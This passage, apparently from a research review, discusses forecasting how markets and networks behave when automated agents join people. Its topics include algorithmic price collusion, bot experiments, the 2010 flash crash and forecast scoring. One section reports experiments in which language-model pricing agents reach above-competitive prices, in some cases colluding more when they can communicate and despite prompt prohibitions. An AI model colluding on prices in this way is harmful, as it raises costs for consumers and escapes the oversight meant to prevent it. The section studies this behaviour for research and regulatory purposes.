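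Firms could train their programs in a simulator first. Calvano and colleagues tested whether this would help by giving trained programs new opponents. The profit gain fell from 85 to about 20 per cent, because each pair had developed its own way of coordinating. It then mostly recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reports that other researchers have found that collusion gives way to competitive prices when programs face new opponents. Training in a simulator therefore at best shortens the time programs need to learn to collude in the market.

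Frick tried a more modern learning method, which updates its estimates for many similar prices at once. It needed about 50,000 periods, or nearly six years if prices change hourly. But the average profit gain was only about 30 per cent, less than the 40 per cent that firms would have gained by choosing prices at random. The evidence that firms punish price cuts is also less convincing than in the original experiment. A price cut was unprofitable in 36 per cent of tests after 50,000 periods, compared with 41 per cent after 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to competitive. The faster method therefore largely removes the objection about learning time, but the evidence of collusion is much weaker.

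A program also gives up profit while it learns by trying out prices at random. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) criticises simulations that let programs explore without limit. Studies disagree about how exploration affects the result. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) cites work in which programs that explored enough did not collude at all. Asker and colleagues traced high prices to the way Q-learning updates one number at a time. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a reply by Calvano and colleagues, maintains that such programs do learn genuine collusion if they explore at random.

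The most basic doubt about realism is whether firms use Q-learning at all. Calvano and colleagues chose it because it is simple and popular among computer scientists, but conceded that little is known about the software that firms use. The 2025 review finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing.

### Laboratory markets and petrol stations

People have rarely colluded without communicating in laboratory markets with three sellers, and almost never in larger ones, although some later experiments found more collusion. Tsvetkova and colleagues report that algorithms often collude more than people do in small markets, and that markets with both algorithms and people can be more collusive than all-human ones.

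Hans-Theo Normann and Martin Sternberg tested mixed markets in which an algorithm set the prices of one firm and people set the others. Like the machines in the stag hunt, the algorithm had a fixed policy, in this case a version of tit-for-tat for several players. Prices were significantly higher than in all-human markets when there were three firms, but the difference was not significant when there were four. Telling people that an algorithm was present did not significantly affect collusion.

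The firm with the algorithm earned less than its human rivals, which benefited from the high prices without doing as much to maintain them. If firms copied the most profitable firm in their market, this algorithm would not spread, even though it raised prices for everyone. A forecast that multiplied the effect of one algorithm by an assumed adoption rate would not account for this.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing became widely available in 2017, according to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023). Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied the margin between the stations' costs and prices. They could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in pricing, such as more frequent adjustments. Frick reports that average margins rose by almost a third when nearby competitors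 both adopted the software, but did not change significantly when only one did. The increase took about two years.

The German result agrees with the simulations on the direction of the effect, on the gradual rise in margins, and on the most distinctive feature, that collusion takes more than one firm. But the simulations did not forecast it in any stricter sense, because nobody had calibrated them to petrol stations or published a predicted margin in advance.

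The simulated and German figures don't match particularly well either. In the simulated market, the competitive price is about 47 per cent above cost, and one common outcome is a price 78 per cent above cost. That makes the margin about two-thirds higher than under competition, which is roughly twice the German increase. A simulation with petrol stations' costs and customers might give a quite different figure. The time scales also differ by a factor of almost fifty.

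The pace at which German margins rose doesn't identify the mechanism. Byrne and de Roos found that human managers also took a couple of years to learn to coordinate petrol prices. Station managers may have worked out how competitors' software responded and adjusted their own software's settings, or the software's designers may have built in a rule that discouraged price cuts. Both explanations fit the rise in margins as well as Q-learning does, which makes this another case of equifinality. They would lead to different forecasts for a new market, and a regulator would have to examine the software to choose between them.

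### Language models that set prices

Language models avoid the long training because they already contain a good deal of information about prices and competition. Sara Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents into the market Calvano's team had used and told them to maximise long-run profit. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes the set-up, which ran for 300 periods. The agents reached prices above the competitive level. The table converts the learning times to hourly price changes.

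| Program | Periods | Time at one price an hour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning (Calvano and colleagues) | About 850,000 | 97 years | Profit gain of 70 to 90 per cent |
| Faster reinforcement learning (Frick) | About 50,000 | 5.7 years | Profit gain of about 30 per cent |
| GPT-4 (Fish and colleagues) | 300 | 12.5 days | Prices above the competitive level |

The objection about time therefore no longer protects consumers, but the new difficulty is that the outcome depends on how the instructions are worded. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment of this kind with two prompts. One told the agents to avoid anything that undermined profitability, while the other mentioned that undercutting the competitor could increase sales. Fish and colleagues found higher prices with the first kind of wording, although neither version mentioned collusion.

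An instruction in the prompt can also prevent high prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two patient agents running on GPT-5-mini raised prices by 57 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. When the GPT-5-mini agents were told to avoid collusion, the figure was minus 29 per cent. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* summarises another study in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while a mechanism for enforcing the prohibition did. Regulators therefore can't yet rely on prompt instructions to prevent collusion.

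Using different models does not reliably help either, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects*. In the fragility paper, a larger model sometimes set a high price and a smaller one followed. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where both buyers and sellers make offers, sellers colluded more when they could write to each other, and GPT-4.1 colluded more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Regulatory oversight could curb the collusion, but less so when the agents were under pressure to trade quickly.

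All these markets are simulated, and the double auctions left out the human supervision that pricing systems normally have. The results give good reason to expect that language models can sustain high prices within days, but they can't be used to forecast how high prices would be in a particular market, because that depends on instructions that firms have not yet written and can quickly change.

### Learning that never settles

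Researchers who simulate populations in which everyone adapts usually look for an equilibrium. In *ADAGE* (Evans, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025), for example, a government learns to set taxes while simulated households learn how much to work and save. The households' policies take the tax rates as an input, so they can respond to a new rate without retraining, which is one answer to the Lucas critique. The program updates the government and the households in turn, searching for a point at which neither can do better. This kind of method is guaranteed to converge only under special conditions, and Evans and colleagues accept approximate solutions.

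Some learners never settle on a fixed strategy. In 2002, Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Doyne Farmer studied two players who learn rock-paper-scissors by choosing more often the moves that have worked well. They assumed that one player's gain is always the other's loss, that a tie slightly favours one of them, and that the players never forget past results. Depending on the starting point, the players' strategies either cycle regularly or change chaotically, meaning that two runs that start almost identically eventually look nothing alike.

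More precise measurement helps little in a chaotic system. If an error doubles every 20 rounds, measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 200 rounds. Some quantities are still predictable. Over a long period, each player in this game chooses rock, paper and scissors about a third of the time each, even though nobody can predict how they will be playing in a particular week far in the future.

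Tobias Galla and Farmer asked in 2013 how common such behaviour is. They randomly generated two-player games with many possible moves and had the players learn by a rule that includes a rate of forgetting. When players forgot quickly, they settled on a single outcome. When they had long memories and broadly shared interests, there were a great many stable outcomes, and the starting point determined which one they reached. When they had long memories and opposed interests, learning was often chaotic, and their payoffs changed little for long periods and then swung sharply, much as prices do in financial markets.

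A forecaster may therefore be able to predict the kind of behaviour from how fast the participants forget and how much their interests conflict. Even if learning in a market is chaotic, she could still estimate how often violent swings occur. But Galla and Farmer's result covers typical random two-player games with a particular learning rule, and real markets and roads have structure that random games lack.

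The pricing simulations resemble the case with many stable outcomes. Competing firms share an interest in high prices, and Calvano's programs nearly always settled down, though at prices that varied from run to run. Q-learning programs are not generally guaranteed to settle when they play each other, so Calvano and colleagues had to run theirs to find out whether they would. A sensible forecast for such a market is a distribution of prices over many runs.

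### When rational players cannot predict each other

Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that perfect rationality can itself make prediction impossible. Their argument concerns games like matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. Small random amounts, drawn once at the start, change each player's payoffs, and neither player knows the other's payoffs.

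Suppose both players have learned to predict each other well. A perfectly rational player chooses heads or tails for certain unless her prediction makes the two exactly equal in value. If she is certain to choose heads, her opponent will learn to predict and exploit this. She will then expect his response and switch to tails, which makes his prediction wrong. The predictions could stay right only if both players remained exactly indifferent, and the probability of this is zero because the payoffs are random and unknown. Foster and Young showed that in such games at least one player keeps making substantially wrong predictions, whatever learning rules the players use.

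The proof fails unless the players have opposed interests, are uncertain about each other's payoffs, and always choose exactly the best action. In 2003, Foster and Young showed that players who optimise only approximately, and who occasionally test and replace their beliefs about each other, can be close to equilibrium most of the time. The theorem is also about what the players can predict, whereas an outsider who has the code of two pricing programs can run them against each other. She cannot do the same for a mixed population because she has no such copy of the people in it.

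The result matters most where one side gains by being unpredictable, such as spammers facing a spam filter or traders trying to guess each other's next order. It matters much less on a road, where nearly everyone benefits from predictable driving. Fixing one side's policy would remove the feedback. Q-learning, for instance, converges on the best response under certain conditions if its environment stays the same, so a company could suspend updates during a trial to make it easier to forecast. In a contest, though, the other side would meanwhile learn to beat the fixed policy.

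## Networks and reaction speed

In the stag hunt, everyone met partners at random, and in the simulated pricing markets, all firms set their prices simultaneously. In practice, people deal mostly with a few others, and a program may act thousands of times while a person makes one decision. Both the pattern of contacts and the difference in speed can change the collective result, even if the agents, their policies and the automated share p stay the same.

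### Three bots among twenty players

In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) varied the position of three simple bots in a network. They ran 230 sessions with 4,000 people recruited online. Each session had 20 players, who could each choose green, orange or purple at any time. The group had five minutes to get every pair of linked players onto different colours, and everyone earned more the sooner the group finished. Players saw only their own colour and those of their direct neighbours.

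A group can fail to remove every colour clash even if each player makes the best choice they can see. If a player has one green neighbour, one orange and one purple, she clashes with one of them whichever colour she picks. If that neighbour is in the same position, neither can do better by changing, and the clash lasts until someone else changes colour even though their own neighbours' colours give them no reason to. Without bots, 20 of 30 groups finished in time.

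In most of the other sessions, bots replaced three players, so p was 0.15. Every 1.5 seconds, each bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random in 10 or 30 per cent of their decisions. The bots sat in the three positions with the most neighbours, the three with the fewest, or three chosen at random. The results come from the paper's supplement, *Locally Noisy Autonomous Agents Improve Global Human Coordination in Network Experiments SI*. Groups that never finished are counted as taking 300 seconds.

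| Position of the bots | No random choices | 10% random | 30% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most neighbours | 171 s (12 of 20 finished) | 103 s (17 of 20) | 298 s (10 of 20) |
| Fewest neighbours | 267 s (10 of 20) | 159 s (13 of 20) | 71 s (14 of 20) |
| Random | 300 s (9 of 20) | 269 s (11 of 20) | 297 s (10 of 20) |

Groups of people alone took a median of 232 seconds. Only the central bots with 10 per cent random choices reduced this significantly, by 55.6 per cent (P = 0.015). The condition with a median of 71 seconds did not differ significantly from people alone, and six of its 20 groups never finished. A single P value of 0.015 among nine comparisons is not overwhelming evidence, although an overall test also found that the conditions differed (P = 0.024). The experiment is therefore better evidence that the arrangement of bots matters than that this arrangement is the best.

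The bots also changed how people played with each other. Central bots that never chose at random reduced the number of clashes, but people also became more predictable and stayed stuck for longer in the clashes that remained. Bots that chose at random 30 per cent of the time unsettled the whole network. When bots chose at random 10 per cent of the time, well-connected people tried unusual colours more often and people at the edge of the network tried them less often. Deadlocks then became shorter, even between people with no link to a bot. The benefit was greatest in networks with few possible solutions, and labelling the bots made no significant difference.

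Among the 30 groups without bots, those whose three best-connected players sometimes, but not too often, chose a locally bad colour solved the puzzle most reliably. A forecaster could have guessed from this that slightly random bots would help in central positions.

Shirado and Christakis had the bots make a decision every 1.5 seconds because people took about that long to click on a colour in a preliminary test. A bot's random choice usually lasts at least until its next decision, which gives its neighbours time to react. A bot that decided ten times as fast could undo most of its random choices before anyone responded, so the same policy might have little effect.

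### When cooperative bots help

Everyone in the colour game wants the same result. Bots have a harder time helping when each person gains by letting others contribute. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011), 24 players, each with five neighbours, decided in every round how many of their points to contribute to a pool that benefited their neighbourhood. In some sessions, programs played four of the positions and always contributed everything.

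People contributed more when these four programs were spread out so that nearly every person had exactly one as a neighbour. The programs helped less when they were placed in two pairs. People with two fully cooperative neighbours gave less than people with one, perhaps because so much generosity made free-riding tempting. People two links away from a program gave slightly less than people in the same positions did in groups without programs. In groups made up only of people, changing the network from separate cliques to random links made no significant difference. Most combinations of network and treatment had only two to nine sessions.

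In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) added similar bots to groups of people, and cooperation declined much as it did without them, whether the bots always cooperated or played tit-for-tat. In each of 30 rounds, people could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. Sixteen people played with 16 bots, so p was 0.5, but each bot had only one link, and at the start bots made up about 18 per cent of an average person's neighbours.

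The two studies may disagree partly because they used different measures. Suri and Watts compared average contributions, while Shirado and Christakis looked at the change from the first round to the last. Bots could raise the average without stopping a decline.

Shirado and Christakis then let the bots offer people a chance to change their links, and the kind of change they offered proved decisive.

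| What the bots suggested | People cooperating in the first round | People cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no bots) | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random changes | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New links to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting links to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

New links to cooperators gave defectors more people to exploit, while cutting links let cooperators form clusters. Part of the benefit came from more frequent chances to change partners. The suggestions raised the share of pairs that could change their link in a round from 5 to 16 per cent, and even random suggestions stopped the decline. Each condition had only eight groups.

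The timing of the bots' suggestions also mattered. In a further experiment, a single bot with five links suggested cutting ties for as long as a person had defecting neighbours, and afterwards offered new links to cooperators. This raised cooperation among 16 people, even though more than half of the bot's interventions in the later rounds were offers of new links, which had done harm when bots made them from the beginning.

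A cooperative bot with fixed links can set an example only for its neighbours. A bot that changes links also affects whom people meet later, even if it has no contact with them by then. This is probably the main reason for the difference. However, the rule about cutting links to defectors does not carry over reliably to other settings.

McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, tested a similar rule in a game with the same payoffs but half as many rounds. Cooperation started at 69.5 per cent on average across all their groups. It ended at 42.8 per cent in fixed networks, 61.2 per cent with the rule, and 77.7 per cent with an AI planner that recommended links. Unlike the bots of 2020, the planner could see everyone's choices. It often linked defectors to cooperators in the early rounds, and it moved defectors into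 small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods.

The planner had learned its policy in games with simulated people. These simulated people were evidently realistic enough to train the planner, but that does not show that they would accurately predict the level of cooperation.

A bot's influence may also spread further than the experiment by Suri and Watts suggests. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, found that people who had played with an uncooperative bot later cooperated less with a new human partner, while bots playing tit-for-tat encouraged later cooperation. Participants in Suri and Watts's experiment kept the same five neighbours throughout a game, so they had no new partners to carry such habits to.

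### Forecasts from the shape of a network

Shirado, Hou and Jung (2023), in *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, placed five players in a line. In each round, a player could give away 30 units, which were useless to her but valuable to her neighbours. Each player's chance of finding a partner can be forecast from her position in the line, assuming that players keep choosing a neighbour at random until two choose each other and become exclusive partners. The probability is 0.625 for the players at the ends, 1 for those next to them, and 0.75 for the one in the middle.

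If the middle player never shares, the other four form two pairs and all find a partner. If a player next to an end never shares, the end player has no partner, and two of the other three compete for the same one. Before collecting data, the researchers therefore predicted that a bot that never shared would make people more satisfied if it was in the middle and less satisfied if it was next to an end.

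Both predictions came true. Average satisfaction rose from 0.59 to 1.10 when the bot was in the middle and fell from 0.35 to −0.16 when it was next to an end. But the evidence is weak, with one-sided P values of 0.044 and 0.049. The theory also wrongly implied that a bot that returned what it received would not make people more satisfied in any position, when in fact it did so next to an end.

A simulation with the correct network can still give the wrong forecast if it uses the wrong rule for how people choose their moves. In *Coordination on Networks*, Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues (2013) had people play the stag hunt on a network of tight cliques and on a random one. The cliques reached the better outcome more often in simulations, but not in the laboratory. The simulated players always chose the best reply to their neighbours' last moves, which real people did not always do. The simulation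 matched the laboratory results once it used the rule people actually followed.

The best place to put bots also depends on the task. According to Tsvetkova and colleagues, cooperative bots work best when they are widely dispersed in networks where everyone has a similar number of links, and when they are central in networks where a few members have most of the links. Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (*Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, 2026) warn that a structure that helps with one task can hurt with another. Densely linked groups do well on easy problems because good solutions spread quickly. Sparser networks often do better on hard problems because they preserve more alternatives. Most of that evidence comes from groups made up only of people or only of AI agents.

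### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC, which regulate American futures and share markets, published a joint report that September. Two blog posts, *Flash Crash report released* (2010) and *sec cftc issues report on may 6 2010* (2010), reprint its summary and lessons.

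The crash began in a futures contract called the E-mini, whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. Prices were already falling because of worries about European debt when a fund began to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars. Its algorithm was set to sell contracts equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

| Time (p.m.) | What happened |
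|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's algorithm starts selling. High-frequency traders are among the first buyers and build up a holding of about 3,300 contracts. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | These traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings. The price falls by about 3 per cent in four minutes. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, many of them with each other, but buy only about 200 more than they sell. |
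| 2:45:28 | The exchange halts trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices then stabilise and begin to recover. |
| By about 3:00 | Most shares are trading near their earlier prices again. |

In the share markets, many automated systems stopped trading automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could check what was happening. Each pause made sense for the individual firm, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some shares traded at one cent and others at $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*.

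The same fund had made a sale at least as large within the previous year, using a mixture of manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May. Traders were also more nervous that day, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of speed, but it shows that order size alone was a poor guide to the outcome.

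A simplified calculation shows how a rule based on volume can go wrong among fast traders. Suppose that other people trade N contracts a minute, that the algorithm sells S, and that fast traders pass each contract it sells on k more times within the minute. In the next minute, the algorithm sells

0.09 × (N + (1 + k)S)

Let N be 10,000. If nobody resells (k = 0), the algorithm's sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. If k is 5, they settle at nearly 2,000, and if k is 9, at 9,000. If k is above roughly 10, sales keep growing until the algorithm runs out of contracts. Long-term investors are no more willing to buy in any of these cases. The algorithm sells faster only because the same contracts change hands more often, and the regulators warned in their report that high volume in a volatile market does not necessarily mean there are many buyers.

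### The dispute over the cause

According to the report, the fund's sale triggered the fall and the reaction of automated traders made it so steep. The exchange that runs the E-mini market disagreed, pointing out that the fund accounted for less than 9 per cent of trading while its algorithm was running, and that it made more than half of its sales while prices were rising again.

Views on the fast traders differed too. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* quotes an analyst who took the report to clear them of responsibility and added that there had been no market manipulation. But in 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that he intended to cancel, and claimed that this had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, although how much his orders mattered remains disputed.

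Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used records of individual E-mini transactions to compare 6 May with the three days before it. When prices fell, high-frequency traders kept trading quickly and avoiding large holdings, as they always had. On ordinary days, other buyers soon bought their contracts, but on 6 May too few of those buyers were left. The traders' policy had a different collective effect that day even though it had not changed, so they could have made the crash worse without starting it.

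A model of fast traders fitted to ordinary days could therefore have described them quite well. It would have shown that they rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts between them, about a twentieth of what the fund wanted to sell. Someone who also knew the fund's plan could have forecast that the traders would soon start passing contracts on. But nobody outside the fund knew the plan, and the data from calm days contained few examples of firms switching off their systems. In Haavelmo's terms, the safety rules behind these shutdowns had potential influence but almost no factual influence until that afternoon. A model without those rules could perhaps have predicted the direction of the price, but would have been unlikely to predict the trades at one cent.

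In 2012, Mark Paddrik and colleagues built an agent-based model of the E-mini market. They gave several types of trader different speeds and order-placing habits, but no other strategy, and matched each type's share of trading to real data. The model reproduced typical patterns of price changes on normal days. When they added a large automated sale, it produced a crash similar to the real one.

This shows that the regulators' explanation is sufficient in the simulated market. It does not rule out the others, since the researchers knew what had happened and supplied the sale themselves. They also had to assume that traders keep their habits during a crash, which is reasonable for the fast traders, given what Kirilenko and colleagues found, but less so for the firms that withdrew. Because the model contained a single market, it could not show how the collapse spread to individual shares.

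### Wikipedia's bots

Slow agents can also cause problems for a group. Mixed groups performed poorly in *Human-agent coordination in a group formation game*, and Tsvetkova and colleagues attribute this to the bots adapting more slowly than the people.

Wikipedia's bots correct links, sort articles and remove vandalism. *Even Good Bots Fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) counted how often editors reverted each other in 13 language editions over ten years. On the English site, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average person reverted other people three times. People often responded within minutes, but bots typically took about a month, because they work through the articles in turn and Wikipedia limits how fast they may edit. The researchers interpreted many of these exchanges as conflicts, some of which lasted for years.

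Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker re-examined the reverts later in 2017 and concluded instead that most reverts between bots were routine maintenance, and relatively few were real conflicts. The counting method treats any edit that restores an earlier version of a page as a revert. Suppose an editor renames an article and a bot updates a page that points to it. If someone later restores the old name, a second bot changes that page back. The second bot's edit counts as a revert, although both bots worked correctly.

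Tsvetkova and Taha Yasseri, who both worked on the original study, and two of Tsvetkova's colleagues from the 2024 review now describe the exchanges much as Geiger and Halfaker did, adding that some reflected disagreements between the bots' owners. A model could therefore have predicted the number of reverts perfectly and still have forecast a conflict that mostly did not exist. A two-week trial would have been too short, because bots that take a month to respond would hardly have reacted to each other by then.

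Having both fast and slow agents can also make a system more robust. When ClueBot NG, a fast bot that removes vandalism, once stopped working, slower programs and human editors eventually caught up. A forecast based on the bot alone would have overestimated the damage, and a forecast of only the articles' final state would have left out the delay.

### What a forecast must record

For a network, the forecaster needs to know who meets whom as well as the automated share p. In the 2020 experiment, bots were half the players but 18 per cent of everyone's neighbours, whereas a model with random encounters would have predicted half. If links can change, the forecaster also needs to know how often people get a chance to change them, who suggests the changes, and whether suggestions depend on how people have behaved. On a social network, the company's recommendation system may supply many of these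 suggestions, so changing that system could alter the result even if every account kept the same policy.

Agents' reaction times determine how often to take measurements and for how long. Neither prices recorded once a minute nor a simulation with one-minute steps would show the 14 seconds in which fast traders passed contracts around, or the five-second halt that followed. A trial must also last long enough for the slowest agents to react, which on Wikipedia would take several months. Because an average over all agents hides this range, reaction times should be measured separately for each type, preferably under stress as well as in normal conditions. For traders, the record should also include how much they are willing to hold and what makes them stop trading.

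A forecast should also include limits on the whole system. After the crash, American exchanges began a trial that halted trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved 10 per cent or more within five minutes. Some economists have proposed a different limit, under which an exchange would collect orders and process them in batches, so that traders would gain little from being slightly faster.

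A model has to let participants respond to such limits before they take effect. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that stopped share trading for 15 minutes if prices fell by 5 per cent and for the rest of the day if they fell by 7 per cent. The market reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, when trading lasted less than half an hour. Many observers thought that investors had rushed to sell before the next halt could stop them. The authorities suspended the rule that week.

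## Testing forecasts before and during deployment

China's regulators learned how investors would respond to the trading halts only after the rule took effect. A forecaster can test her model earlier, on data that someone else has withheld from her. The most informative data to withhold come from mixed populations with a larger share of automated agents than the ones she used to build her model.

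### Hiding the higher shares

Suppose researchers have records of traffic in which the share of automated vehicles ranges from 0 to 50 per cent. They give two teams the records for shares up to 10 per cent and withhold the rest. One team has a descriptive model and the other an explanatory model. Each team calibrates its model and hands over a finished program. The researchers run both programs at the higher shares and compare the output with the withheld records.

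Modellers more often set aside a random fifth of their data for testing. This test would be too easy here, because both parts of the data would include roads at every share, so a model could do well just by interpolating between known cases.

Both teams need the same information about the machines, since a measured headway improves either kind of model. The descriptive team must be free to enter its best model, such as one with a separate gap for each kind of encounter, because beating a crude average would prove little. The researchers should also enter a forecast that takes no skill, such as "nothing will change", to see whether either model is worth building. Each team can use the hidden records only once, because a team that sees its score, revises its model and tries again is in effect calibrating the model to those records.

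Traffic researchers don't yet have such records at scale. Laboratory groups are an easier place to start, because an experimenter can choose the number of bots. She can also try a method on data from a simulated population whose rules she knows, to check whether it could detect a given kind of adaptation. Neither approach can test a forecast about people who have lived among machines for years.

### Scoring a probability

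A forecaster who gives a jam a 70 per cent chance is neither right nor wrong when the jam appears. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures how good such forecasts are:

score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a low score is good. The table uses invented numbers for four hidden roads.

| Automated share | Did stop-and-go waves form? | Descriptive model: probability | Score | Explanatory model: probability | Score |
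|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Yes | 80% | 0.04 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | No | 80% | 0.64 | 30% | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | No | 70% | 0.49 | 10% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | No | 70% | 0.49 | 10% | 0.01 |
| Average | | | 0.42 | | 0.09 |

Someone who always answered 50 per cent would score 0.25, so the descriptive model did worse than a shrug. But it did better than its rival at the share closest to the data it was fitted to, which is a good reason to report the score at each share as well as the average. (Four roads are far too few for a real verdict, especially if all the cars run the same software.)

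The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. If she thinks that the probability is r and states f, her expected score is

r(1 − f)² + (1 − r)f² = (f − r)² + r(1 − r)

The last term doesn't depend on what she states, so her expected score is lowest when f equals r. Scoring the absolute difference between probability and outcome, instead of its square, would encourage exaggeration. With r = 0.7, an honest forecaster would expect a score of 0.42, while one who claimed to be certain would expect 0.30, which is better.

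A similar rule works for quantities such as lane capacity. The score is the average distance between the simulated values and the real one, minus half the average distance between two simulated values drawn at random. If a model gives 2,300 and 2,500 cars an hour equal chances and the real figure is 2,400, the score is 100 − 50 = 50, the same as for a single-value forecast that was wrong by 50 cars an hour.

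### Keeping every parameter set that fits

To state a probability, a modeller needs more than one calibrated version of her model. With an agent-based model, which computes each agent's actions separately, she usually has no formula for how probable the real data would be under given parameters. Simulation-based inference replaces the formula with many runs of the model. In the simplest version, she repeatedly draws a set of parameter values from the range she considers possible (the prior), runs the model, and keeps the set if the result is close to the real data. The sets she keeps approximate the posterior, which measures how plausible each set is given the data.

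Suppose a modeller finds that 400 of 10,000 parameter sets reproduce the queue on a road without automated cars. She runs all 400 again at p = 0.3, and the queue shrinks in 300 of them. Her forecast is a 75 per cent chance of a shorter queue, which researchers can score.

This method wastes most of its runs. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*, Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) instead trained neural networks on simulated economies to estimate from a run's output which parameters had produced it. They then gave a trained network data from a real economy. One parameter, between 0 and 1, describes how much firms consider the size of their workforce when deciding how much to produce. Its standard deviation was 0.29 before the network had any real data. For Austria, 23 years of data reduced this to about 0.14, around an average of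 0.53, so a wide range of values still fits.

Part of the reason is that Wiese and colleagues matched only the average growth of five economic series. A modeller can narrow the range by requiring the model to reproduce several patterns at once, which ecologists call pattern-oriented modelling. If a quarter of the 400 parameter sets also reproduce the near misses on the road, and a quarter of those reproduce how speeds recover as the queue clears, 25 sets remain. This helps with equifinality because mechanisms that produce the same queue often differ in the crashes they cause. But the patterns have to be independent. Total delay and average speed contain nearly the same information, so matching the second after the first would exclude hardly any more sets.

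If no set reproduces all the patterns, the model is missing something. But even a perfect match at p = 0 does not test any mechanism that operates only when automated cars are present, such as a human driver's reaction to a car with no one at the wheel.

### Contests between economic models

Economists have compared explanatory and fitted models on held-back data for years, although the data they hold back comes from later dates rather than from populations with a higher automated share. Central banks often use dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, in which households and firms plan ahead as well as they can. *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone* (2026) summarises earlier research in which these models were no more accurate than simple statistical benchmarks when forecasting more than one quarter ahead.

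In *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) simulated the Austrian economy with nearly 9 million people and firms in 62 industries, all following simple rules of thumb. They started the model at 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, averaged 500 runs each time, and forecast up to three years ahead. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) in the level of GDP, in per cent, converted from their results.

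| Model | 1 quarter | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression: each series depends on its own last value | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.12 | 2.89 |
| Vector autoregression: each of eight series depends on the last values of all eight | 0.45 | 1.78 | 4.06 | 5.83 |
| Error-correction model: adds long-run relations between the series | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.06 |
| DSGE model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.16 | 2.78 |
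| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.97 |

Three years ahead, the agent-based model had little more than half the error of the vector autoregression, which was a weak baseline. It did about as well as the simple autoregression, and a purely statistical model had the lowest error at every horizon in the table. None of the differences in GDP forecast error between the agent-based model and the two autoregressions were statistically significant.

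Poledna and colleagues also gave the models the actual path of exports, imports and government spending. The agent-based model's three-year error then fell from about 3.0 to 1.3 per cent, and the simple autoregression's from 2.9 to 1.4. More than half of each model's error had therefore come from not knowing these outside conditions. It would make sense to score a forecast of a mixed population twice as well, once with the automated share and AI agents that the forecaster expected, and once with the actual ones.

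These tests were easier than real forecasting because the models used revised statistics. Austria's tables of trade between industries, for instance, appear four or five years late.

Di Domenico, Catalano and Riccetti (2025), in *Scaling and forecasting in a data-driven agent-based model*, repeated the Austrian work and extended it to Italy. They too found accuracy comparable to that of basic statistical models, and generally somewhat better two to three years ahead. Varying the number of agents in the Austrian simulation from one per 100,000 people to one per person did not change its accuracy. They concluded that the model works mainly as a conventional statistical one, and that the detailed data on firms and industries add little. Because the agents form their expectations with an autoregression, the model's ability to match an autoregression's accuracy may be little evidence that its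 account of individual behaviour is right.

Wiese and colleagues reported much larger gains. Their model has a housing market, more varied households and the calibrated parameters described above. They tested it on 38 countries from 20 starting dates, and its errors in forecasting GDP up to three years ahead were 38 to 63 per cent lower than those of a simple autoregression. The model of Poledna and colleagues, run on the same countries, was 3 to 12 per cent worse than the autoregression. In all 38 countries, the best settings for Wiese and colleagues' model left out each firm's own forecast of its growth and the effect of its own costs and demand on its prices, which is odd for an agent-based model.

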